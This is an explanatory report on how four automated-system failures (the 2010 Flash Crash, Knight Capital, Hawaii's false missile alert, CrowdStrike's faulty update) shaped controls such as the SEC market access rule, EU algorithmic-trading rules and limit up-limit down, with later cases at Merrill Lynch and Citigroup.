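# Regulatory reforms after Knight Capital, the Flash Crash, Hawaii's false alert and CrowdStrike

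## The four failures and how to judge a reform

Single-action propagation is the spread of one erroneous order, command or update through connected automated systems before anyone can stop it. Four cases are well known. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, a large automated sale of futures helped set off a collapse in US share prices that lasted about 20 minutes. On 1 August 2012, the stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after a technician missed one server in a software release. On 13 January 2018, an emergency officer in Hawaii sent a false missile warning to the whole state. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty file that crashed millions of Windows computers.

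Regulators and companies responded with controls such as automatic checks on orders, pauses in trading, second sign-offs on alerts and gradual software releases. People who build or oversee AI agents (AI systems that act through software tools, for example by placing trades or changing files) may want to borrow these controls. How well a control would transfer depends on what it does to an action already under way, which is easiest to see by following the action in each of the four failures from start to finish.

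### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

US markets had opened to bad news about European debt, and by 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual-fund group began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it held. Its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints most of the official summary by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the summary, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within seconds, passed the contracts among themselves. Volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier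 sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

Using account-level records, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found in *The Flash Crash* that the market's short-term middlemen together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. The E-Mini lost over 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

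Many individual shares kept falling. Dealers' systems had paused automatically, so the only bids left for orders to sell at any price were stub quotes, placeholders at which nobody expected to trade. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% different from those minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. Accenture was at $41.01 at 2:40, and Financial Planning's *Accenture CFO on Flash Crash* reports 19 trades in its shares at one cent each. The crash briefly erased $862 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010).

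### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router received customers' whole orders, called parent orders, and sent out smaller child orders to fill them. In late July 2012 Knight began loading new code onto the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to open on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted filled shares, which left nothing to make Power Peg stop. A technician failed to load the new code onto the eighth server, and nobody checked the installation.

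The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders produced 4 million executions in 154 stocks, totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%.

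Staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Those servers still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg there too, and the router sent even more orders.

### Hawaii's false alert, 13 January 2018

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency is an alert originator, which means it is authorised to write and send public emergency alerts. Its messages go through IPAWS, the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). From there they reach radio and television over the Emergency Alert System (EAS) and mobile phones as Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA).

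Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) with a timeline from its investigators. At 8:05 a.m., during a shift change, a night supervisor started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded call. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the words "this is not a drill", contrary to the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's script. Three officers heard it. The one at the alert terminal, who later said they had missed the word "exercise", chose the live template from a menu that also held the test templates. At 8:07 the officer clicked "yes" at the software's confirmation prompt. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* gives the message as "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

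The agency learned of the mistake almost at once. The officer's phone sounded at 8:08, and by 8:09 the director was telling the governor. At 8:12 the agency sent a cancellation, which stopped retransmission but did not remove the alert from anyone's screen or announce an all-clear. The first public denial came on social media at 8:20. An official did not log in to the alerting software to write a correction until 8:31, and it went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert.

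### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor runs partly in the kernel, the core of an operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. The company keeps installed sensors current with content updates, which are files of detection data, not new versions of the software. In February 2024 it released a sensor version that could read a new type of detection rule. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of that type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for months because every rule the company sent had a wildcard, a setting that matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never had to look at the missing value.

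The file of 19 July contained a rule that did test field 21. CrowdStrike's Content Validator, which checks such files before release, used the 21-field definition and passed the file. On each machine, the next relevant notification from Windows made the sensor look for a 21st value that was not there. The sensor read memory past the end of its list, and the machine crashed.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that "millions" of machines were affected. The usual figure of about 8.5 million is Microsoft's estimate. Repairs began by hand. Meyers (2024) told a House subcommittee that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage.

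### The order of events

The market access rule came before Knight's failure, though short histories tend to pair each disaster with the rule that followed it and treat this one as Knight's legacy. The rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach a trading venue. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 and required compliance from 14 July 2011, with an extension for some parts until 30 November. The whole rule was therefore in force when Knight failed in August 2012. Knight became the first firm that the SEC charged under it and agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, according to an SEC press release (2013).

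Regulators introduced price controls on a different timetable. A circuit breaker is a rule that halts activity automatically when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In June 2010, five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved circuit breakers for S&P 500 stocks that stopped trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Their replacement, limit up-limit down (LULD), bars trades in a stock outside a moving price band and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) dates LULD's approval to May 2012 and its first day of operation to 8 April 2013. Knight's trading failure happened between those dates, while the older circuit breakers were still in use.

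Knight failed even though a rule was already in place. Its compliance staff had compared the firm's controls with the rule and concluded that they satisfied it, and the chief executive, believing the same, had signed an annual certificate in March 2012. A firm can sincerely think it meets a rule while its machines do not, and that is a harder problem than a missing rule, which can be solved by writing one. In Hawaii and at CrowdStrike, the failure came first, as is usual, and the changes followed within weeks.

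### What counts as a single action

None of the four failures had only one cause. Knight's loss required a function moved in 2005, a reused flag and a server that missed an update. The mismatch behind CrowdStrike's outage had been in the sensor for five months. "Single" refers to the last step, the order, click or file that turned a dormant fault into harm. Focusing on that step is useful because a control can intercept it, whereas nobody can list every dormant fault in advance.

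The word "erroneous" fits the Flash Crash poorly because the fund meant to sell what it sold. In a reply quoted in Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME called the orders legitimate hedging and pointed out that they made up 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while they were being executed. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) found "no one culprit". A second paper titled *The Flash Crash*, by Menkveld and Yueshen, offers what it calls suggestive evidence that the trading that normally keeps prices in line between markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on the buyers in one market.

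The CME's percentages are correct, but they compare the fund's sale with total volume, and much of the volume that afternoon was the same contracts being traded back and forth. In one 14-second stretch, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with about 200 more than they started with. Net selling is a better measure. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 contracts more than investors adding to theirs bought. The fund's algorithm alone sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the whole gap. So the sale was probably necessary for the crash, though in a calmer market it would not have been enough to cause one.

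The error was in a setting that ignored price and time, while the decision to sell was sound or at least ordinary. With that qualification, the case belongs with the other three. It is also the hardest of the four to design a control for, because the customer intended the order and would have confirmed it if asked.

### Six points at which a control can act

A person or a program starts an action, which passes through machinery and takes effect in the world. A control can intervene at six points.

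1. Who may start it. Permissions settle which people or programs can issue an order, an alert or an update, and whether they can do so alone. In Hawaii one officer could alert the entire state without a colleague's agreement.

2. The check before release. Software or a second person examines the action after someone has started it and before it goes out. A hard limit blocks a failing action outright, while a soft limit warns and lets the operator override it. Hawaii's "are you sure" prompt was about as soft as a limit can be. Position matters as much as strictness. Knight had checks on orders on their way into the router, but the error arose inside the router, downstream of them.

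3. The limit on spread. Some wrong actions will pass any check, so a control can cap how far each one reaches. A ceiling on the money a firm may have at risk does this, and so does a staged release, which sends a change to a small group first and widens it only if nothing fails. CrowdStrike's file had no such stages. Knight's code, oddly enough, did: the firm loaded it onto a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the programme that used the flag opened only on 1 August, so the early stages ran without the very orders that would have exposed the fault.

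4. The stop. A circuit breaker halts activity by itself. A kill switch disconnects a system at once, by hand or automatically. The CME had a working circuit breaker on 6 May 2010, whereas Knight's router stayed connected to the market while staff hunted for the bug.

5. The reversal. Cancelling trades, withdrawing a file and correcting an alert all try to undo what has already happened. Each is also a new action that can go wrong, as Knight found when it removed good code from seven servers. And some harm stays out of reach. Hawaii's cancellation recalled nothing, and after the Flash Crash the exchanges cancelled only trades at least 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half price had no remedy.

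6. The report. Someone has to tell the people who can act, and later the people who must learn from it. Knight's systems began e-mailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error at about 8:01 on the morning of the failure, nearly an hour and a half before the market opened. They sent 97 of these messages. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

Permissions, checks and limits on spread work before most of the harm is done, while the other controls work during or after it. This timing matters more when the harm can't be undone. Exchanges can return at least part of the money lost in a trading failure, but nobody could give people in Hawaii back the minutes they spent looking for shelter. Nearly all the useful control over a public alert therefore has to come before it is sent.

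### Three questions for judging a control

One test of a reform is whether it works whatever the cause of the error. Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept quoting prices based on data from a weekend test after the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight restricted that system's hours, made it stop quoting after a trade and added a line to a checklist. Ten months later a different system failed for a different reason, and none of those changes was relevant to it. The SEC faulted the firm for fixing only the specific problem that had occurred.

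CrowdStrike made both narrow and general fixes. It changed the Validator to allow only wildcards in field 21 of that one file, which prevents a repeat of 19 July but little else. It also introduced staged releases, which can catch a crash from any bug, including one nobody has thought of. The narrow fix was still worth making because it was quick and the danger was real.

Hawaii's prompt also fails on this question, though less obviously. An "are you sure?" box guards against a slip of the hand, but an officer who believes a missile is coming will confirm the alert. The FCC's final report, quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*, concluded that the officer believed the threat was real. Requiring a second person to confirm guards against mistaken belief as well as slips, since that person might have heard the recording differently.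 The other officers in the room had understood that it was an exercise.

One test of a reform is whether it acts faster than the harm. Knight's eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for each minute the router ran, so a stop that waited for staff to agree on a diagnosis was bound to be expensive. In the Flash Crash, the E-Mini's price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds, and only an automatic pause could have helped. If the wait between stages of a CrowdStrike release is shorter than the time a fault takes to appear, the stages add delay but no safety.

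But a fast control can make things worse if it halts something that other people depend on. On 6 May 2010 two kinds of automatic pause took effect within moments of each other. The CME's pause stopped trading for everyone at once. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, traders could still enter, change and withdraw orders during the five seconds, but no trade could go through until an auction had set a new price. Buyers came back. The dealers' private pauses were also quick, and each was prudent for the firm that used it, but together they took the buyers out of the share market and left the stub quotes.

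One test of a reform is whether its controls are binding. A control can bind legally, so that a regulator can punish a firm for lacking it, or technically, so that the action cannot proceed without it, whatever the operator prefers. Controls often bind in only one of these ways. In 2012 Knight was legally required to have limits that blocked orders, but its router ran without them. The penalty came 14 months later and, at $12 million, was small compared with the loss. Hawaii's agency had revised the written checklist for its missile drill only eight days before the false alert, but the supervisor played a recording that departed from the procedure.

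CrowdStrike's staged releases are the reverse of Knight's case. They are part of the company's own release system, so an engineer in a hurry should find them hard to skip. But CrowdStrike adopted them voluntarily and can loosen them when customers want protection sooner. It faces pressure to do so, because rapid updates are much of what a security firm sells.

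## Checking orders before they reach the market

The market access rule legally requires brokers to have automated controls that block bad orders without human intervention. But each firm sets its own thresholds for blocking orders, and much of the trouble since 2012 has come from those thresholds.

### Trading through someone else's connection

US exchanges accept orders only from members, and members must be registered brokers. Everyone else trades through a broker, under the broker's market participant identifier, a code that shows which member is responsible for an order. By 2010 some customers wanted to use the code without the delay of sending orders through the broker's computers. Brokers let them send orders straight to the exchange, an arrangement called sponsored access. In its extreme form, "naked" access, orders from the customer's algorithm reached the market without any automatic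 check. The broker was legally responsible for trades that it might not know about and could not stop. The SEC (2010) noted that some brokers simply relied on customers' assurances that they had their own controls.

In the release's example, an algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for about 300 shares at about $20, malfunctions and repeats itself. If nobody notices for two minutes, it enters 120,000 orders worth $720 million. A person reading a report of trades is far too slow to prevent that, so the rule requires checks before an order reaches a venue. This requirement made naked access illegal.

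A few of the 47 comment letters objected that the rule was too broad, because ordinary brokerage and a firm's trading for itself did not carry the same risks. The SEC kept the broad scope because malfunctions and typing mistakes can happen whoever composes the order. The broker's duty therefore covers all orders sent through its connection, whether they come from a person, an algorithm or an AI agent. This scope meant that the rule applied to Knight, whose runaway orders came from its own router.

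But the SEC also predicted that conventional brokers' existing controls would already meet most of the rule. Knight's compliance department seems to have assumed much the same. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, the department's assessment was largely a matter of listing existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended, and nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

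Other letters argued that exchanges should run the checks, since every order ends up at a venue and one standard would then apply to everybody. The SEC allowed brokers to use tools that exchanges provide but kept the responsibility with the broker. A good argument for this is that a broker's router may spread a mistake over several venues, and the broker is better placed to add up the total than an exchange that sees only the orders it receives. But a check at the exchange has the advantage of coming after all of the broker's own systems, where Knight had no adequate check.

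### Credit and capital thresholds

Under the rule's financial checks, a broker must set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for itself. The broker's systems must refuse any order that would take the total past either threshold. The checks apply to the total because thousands of orders that are each affordable can together bankrupt a firm.

Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits did not count outstanding orders, and no firm-wide limit could block an order. On 1 August 2012 the unwanted trades accumulated in the 33 Account, an internal account that held several kinds of position, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's unfilled order. Knight had given the account a $2 million limit but had not linked the account to any automatic control on the firm's exposure.

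As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw the position growing on PMON, a monitor that recorded trades after they had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so viewers had to remember them. In heavy trading it ran late and gave wrong figures. Because the 33 Account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where these had come from. The firm knew how to build a better control, since certain strategies in one of its trading groups shut down automatically when they passed their profit-and-loss limits.

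How much would a working limit have saved? Knight's unwanted long and short positions came to about $6.65 billion together, built up over 2,700 seconds:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

If Knight's positions had grown at an even pace, they would have reached a $2 million limit linked to the router in about 0.8 seconds and a $100 million limit in about 41 seconds. Knight lost $460 million on the $6.65 billion, or roughly 7%. A loss of 7% on $100 million would be $7 million.

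The position almost certainly did not grow at an even pace. The failed repair sped up the orders partway through, so the position probably grew more slowly at first than the average suggests. If the early pace was a tenth of the average, the position would have reached the $2 million limit after about eight seconds and the $100 million limit after nearly seven minutes. The cost would still have been much the same, because such a limit caps the size of the position regardless of how long it takes to build. This makes it useful against unforeseen faults, including slow ones.

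The $2 million figure may have been too low to use as a hard limit. At a firm of Knight's size, an account that collected miscellaneous positions from every desk could plausibly pass $2 million on an ordinary day, and a firm will soon raise or remove a limit that keeps stopping legitimate business. But almost any limit in the lower part of the range between $2 million and $6.65 billion would have kept Knight independent.

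### Price, size and duplicate orders

A second group of financial checks screens for apparently mistaken orders. The broker's systems must reject orders that exceed sensible limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, and orders that appear to be duplicates.

The words "over a short period" and "duplicate" matter because Knight's problem was the number of orders, not their size. Its 4 million executions covered 397 million shares, an average of about 100 shares each, so no limit on the size of a single order would have caught them. Each of the 212 parent orders led to nearly 19,000 executions on average.

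Knight had a price control that kept a parent order and its child orders within 9.5% of the best price quoted when the router received the parent. It could not stop a wrong order at a normal price. It also exempted orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, including the 212 parent orders.

The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The comparison is simple in principle. If a customer wants 1,000 shares, the system adds up the shares in child orders already filled or still open, and refuses any child order that would take the total above 1,000. The programmer does not need to anticipate Power Peg or a missed server, because the check only compares what goes in with what comes out. Another part of Knight's order system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but that information never reached the router.

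The comparison has to run where orders leave the router. Knight's existing checks ran before that point, in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled orders internally.

The rule requires regulatory checks as well as financial ones. A broker must refuse orders that break any rule that has to be met before an order is entered, such as the ban on trading during a halt. It must also refuse orders in securities that the customer or the firm may not trade. Only authorised people may use the trading systems, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of executed trades. Many of Knight's runaway orders were short sales, but it had not marked them as short or arranged to borrow the shares, so the SEC charged it under the short-selling rules.

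### Control of the checks, and of the people who fix them

The broker that provides access must keep the checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so a hedge fund cannot run them on the broker's behalf. The only exception is for customers that are registered brokers themselves. The firm providing access may hand over specific checks to such a broker if it has good reason to think that broker can perform them better because it is closer to the final customer.

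The SEC did not charge Knight with breaking this clause, since the router and its settings belonged to the firm. Knight's technology staff had sole control of the system but no instructions about when to disconnect it if it malfunctioned. The SEC wrote that the firm needed clear guidance on this, and dealt with the failing under the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access, which it read as covering software releases and incident response.

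The SEC cited the same general duty in criticising how Knight had installed the code. A written requirement for a second person to check the installation could have revealed the missed server. Retesting Power Peg after the 2005 change could have exposed the fault seven years earlier. The 97 warning e-mails came from a different set of orders, meant for trading before the market opened, which reached the router that morning and produced an error message each time. The e-mails could have alerted Knight to the faulty server while the potential losses were still small, but Knight had no procedure for reviewing them.

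All three remedies would have been cheap, but they are easier to identify in hindsight. A large trading firm produces a huge number of automatic messages, and staff who receive all of them as alerts soon stop reading them. Comparing output with input avoids this problem because it can block an order without anyone reading an alert.

### Annual review and the chief executive's signature

At least once a year, a broker must follow written procedures to review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule. The broker must also keep a written description of the controls for examiners.

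Knight documented its controls late and poorly. The description left out important systems for months, and it did not include the desk behind the test-data loss of October 2011 until July 2012. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting the description before they could assess anything. Some thought the procedures required them to judge the controls, while others thought they only had to confirm that controls existed.

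The certificate stated that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the SEC held that having processes is not the same as complying. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake, and all of them believed that the firm complied.

If the certificate had been worded correctly, it would have met the legal requirements for form, but its contents would have been false. Having to sign gives an executive a personal reason to ask questions, which is useful, but the answers come from the same people who drew up the list of controls. The chief executive is unlikely to ask what happens when the router malfunctions if nobody lower down has asked.

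The 2013 settlement required Knight to hire an independent consultant to examine its software development, routers, incident response and the automatic link between capital limits and orders. An outsider assigned to examine these areas is more likely than an internal reviewer to notice a missing control, but Knight hired one only after the loss.

### Limits too high to matter

Merrill Lynch had the automatic limits that Knight lacked. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm still disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014 because it had set the limits so high that they were useless. For one stock, which traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading.

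Merrill had limits of 25 million shares for some of its trading strategies and cut them to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. The size of the cut suggests that the old limits had little to do with the firm's actual business.

In one of the disruptions, shares in the oil company Anadarko fell 99% on 17 May 2013 and recovered within seconds. Shares in Qualys, a software company, had a similar fall three weeks earlier, and Google's shares dropped nearly 3% in less than a second. Cadwalader's *SEC Settles Charges With Firm For Market Access Rule Violations* (2016) adds that Merrill had not established the required controls for bonds and other fixed-income securities, or adequately reviewed whether its controls were effective.

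Limits tend to drift upwards. When a limit is too low, it blocks a customer's genuine order, the customer complains and someone raises the number that afternoon. A limit that is too high causes no trouble until the day of an error. The rule does little to prevent this drift because it contains no figures. It requires controls "reasonably designed" for the firm's own business, and the SEC deliberately avoided a single standard for brokers as different as a retail firm and one serving high-frequency traders. A universal number would be absurd, but a limit can be tied to something the firm doesn't choose, such as a stock's average daily volume. A limit of 5 million shares in a stock that averages 79,000 a day would then look wrong to anyone who checked.

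Merrill paid $12.5 million, at the time the SEC's largest penalty under the rule. Investment Executive reported that Merrill was fined a further $3 million on behalf of the exchanges. The SEC's announcement listed five other cases, with penalties from $2.44 million for the broker Wedbush to $12 million for Knight. The six penalties total about $43 million, less than a tenth of what Knight lost in 45 minutes. Penalties matter more in a case like Merrill's, where much of the harm from a momentary crash falls on others trading at the time, than for a firm like Knight, whose own losses give it enough reason to avoid errors.

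### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The London case is the most detailed public account of hard and soft limits working together. On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order system had one box for the value of a basket of shares and another for the number of units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the units box, which, at about $7,684 a unit, created a basket of 349 stock orders worth $444 billion.

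The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), published by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, follows the basket through the bank's systems:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
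| They began to trade and automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control stopped them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The system sold $1.4 billion of shares across 13 countries before the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10, 14 minutes after releasing it. An index of continental European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sale, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

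The table shows that only about 0.3% of the basket was sold, but this is weak evidence that the checks worked. The trading system refused seven orders because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. More important, the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads its sales over the day, so it had sold very little when the trader noticed the error. An algorithm designed to sell at once would have left far less time for anyone to step in.

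#### Warnings that a trader could click away

The order system put 711 warnings in a single pop-up window that showed 18 at a time. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, lists 65 warnings about hard limits. The other 646 were soft, and the trader dismissed them all by clicking "Override soft warnings" without scrolling to the end.

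Missing data had already weakened the warnings. The trader checked the basket's value in a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The price feed was not working that morning, so the system used a default price of -1 and displayed -58,000,000. The trader expected 58 million and took the figure as confirmation. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket did trigger, but without the feed its message showed only that the value "cannot be found". Both faults might have been harmless if the system had rejected any basket whose value it could not calculate.

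A second pop-up then displayed the correct value of what remained, about $196 billion, which was more than 3,000 times the intended amount. The trader clicked "OK". Better design could have shortened the earlier list of warnings and put the worst one at the top, but this pop-up already showed the right number. Having just clicked past one window of warnings, the trader probably did the same with the next.

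#### A hard limit in the wrong place

The hard limits worked better, but their scope was narrow. The main one blocked any order above $2 billion in a single stock. It applied to each of the 349 orders separately, so the basket could in theory have reached almost $700 billion without triggering it. London had no hard limit on a basket's total value. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since May 2013, and it stood at $4 billion in 2022. The FCA concluded that the same limit in London would have cancelled the whole basket.

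A $4 billion limit is about 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so it would not have stopped every expensive mistake, but it would have stopped this one. A loose hard limit on the total would have been more useful than hundreds of tighter soft limits on the parts.

Citigroup also had a control that suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. Nobody reviewed it when markets calmed down, and two years later the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders. Limits commonly become too loose through temporary exceptions like this one, and an expiry date on the exception would have prevented it.

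The people monitoring the system reacted no faster than those at Knight. The system produced 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched these alerts was on leave, and the team covering for it called other desks and read the news to find out why the market was falling. A separate risk team's software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

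Citigroup fixed the specific gaps within two weeks. It lowered the limit on each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5% and gave London the $4 billion limit on whole baskets. It also added a hard limit based on an outside reference, which Merrill's limits lacked, and set it at 95% of a stock's average daily volume. London already had this limit for orders that bypassed the trading algorithms, and it would also have cancelled the basket if it had covered orders that went through them.

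#### What the regulators had seen before

In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined it £33.9 million, a total of about £61.6 million after settlement discounts. The PRA had been warning the firm about its trading controls since 2018, and the bank's internal auditors had also found weaknesses.

A limit that its users can edit is a soft limit, however it is classified in the policy. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in equity derivatives changed a maximum-value setting in one of the bank's electronic trading systems 985 times without the required approval.

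In May 2018 an exchange rejected two orders from the bank because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. One was to buy and the other to sell about 3.5 million shares of the same company, so they should have cancelled out. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it into two orders that would fit under the limit, and entered the first before the closing auction ended. They did not notice the rejected sale until afterwards. The exchange's limit had worked as designed, but the staff's repair left the bank with a one-sided purchase that lost $2.7 million. A system that rejects an order also needs to hold back related orders and show them to the person making the repair.

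The Prudential Regulation Authority also faulted the bank for testing each system separately. Nobody had tested what happened to an erroneous order as it passed through the whole chain. The gap at Knight was also between systems that each had an owner.

### The European rules

The European Union specifies controls in more detail than the SEC does. Its directive on financial markets, MiFID II, has applied since January 2018. Under it, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have price collars, which block orders too far from a reference price, and limits on the value of an order, its volume and the number of messages sent to a venue. The directive also prohibits giving clients electronic access without such controls, the same abuse that prompted the American rule.

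European rules require firms to limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself automatically, a requirement with no direct counterpart in the SEC's text. At the limit, the system must disable itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. This control closely fits Knight's failure. Like comparing output with input, it works without anyone diagnosing the fault, and it is easier to build because the system only has to count.

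Firms must also be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all venues immediately in an emergency, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". The American rule has no explicit kill switch requirement, so the SEC had to derive a similar requirement from Knight's general duty to manage risk. The European duty is clearer but might not have been enough for Knight either, because cancelling unexecuted orders does not stop a router from sending new ones. To do that, the switch also has to cut the router's connection to the market.

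Someone also has to decide to use the kill switch. Britain kept the substance of these rules after leaving the EU. In London, the Citigroup trader first saw an unexpected position at 9:07. The response was quick for a person but slow for a kill switch. It took until 9:10:30 to find the cause and cancel the basket, which required several attempts.

The regulation lets a firm override a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have verified the order and a designated person has authorised it. This procedure is sensible, but it applies only when an order has been blocked. If a firm sets its most useful threshold as a warning rather than a block, as Citigroup did with the $100 million limit on baskets, the trader who made the mistake decides whether to proceed. Like the SEC, the EU largely lets firms choose their own thresholds.

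### Rule changes and supervision in 2025 and 2026

Setting reasonable limits is still a problem for some firms. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that supervises American brokers, gave the market access rule its own section in its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA found firms that had set unreasonable capital and credit thresholds and had not documented why they thought them reasonable. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* also notes that firms should fit the checks to their business and document any changes they make to limits during the day. Such a record would not have prevented Citigroup's pandemic exception, but it would have given reviewers evidence of it.

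In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 611, which generally stops a venue from trading at a worse price than one displayed elsewhere. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation* (2026) lists the market access rule among the rules the SEC would amend to reflect the change.

To comply with Rule 611, exchanges use routing brokers to forward orders to other venues with better prices. In 2010, the SEC exempted these brokers from most of the market access rule, on the grounds that another broker had just checked the same orders. It still required them to check for price and size errors and duplicate orders, because a forwarding system can malfunction even when every order entering it is sound.

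If the SEC removes Rule 611, the exception for share orders loses its stated purpose, and the SEC will have to drop the exception or justify it on new grounds. The main question for error control is whether routing brokers will still have to check for mistakes when orders leave their systems. Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, reported in October that proposed changes to Regulation NMS, the set of rules that contains Rule 611, could come in early 2027.

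## Pausing trading when prices move too far

A broker's checks act before an order reaches the market, but orders like Merrill's get through when the broker has set its limits too high. Limit up-limit down (LULD) is the next safeguard. It restricts the price at which an order can trade, regardless of who sent the order or how big it is. Exchanges can therefore apply it without knowing what has gone wrong, but it does not stop an erroneous order that trades at a normal price.

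### How limit up-limit down works

LULD covers almost all US-listed shares and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. in New York. Two data processors, which combine prices from all the exchanges into public feeds, calculate and publish a price band for each stock. Every venue must have procedures to prevent trades outside the band.

The calculation starts from a reference price, which is the average price of the stock's trades over the previous five minutes. The processor keeps recalculating this average, but it updates the reference price only when the new average differs from it by at least 1% and the current reference price has been in effect for at least 30 seconds. The first reference price of the day is normally the opening price.

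The processor then adds and subtracts a percentage to get the upper and lower bands. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) lists the percentages, which depend on the stock's tier and its closing price the day before:

| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

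Tier 1 contains the stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large companies, along with the more heavily traded exchange-traded funds. Everything else is in Tier 2. The percentages double in the last 25 minutes of the trading day for Tier 1 and for the cheapest Tier 2 stocks.

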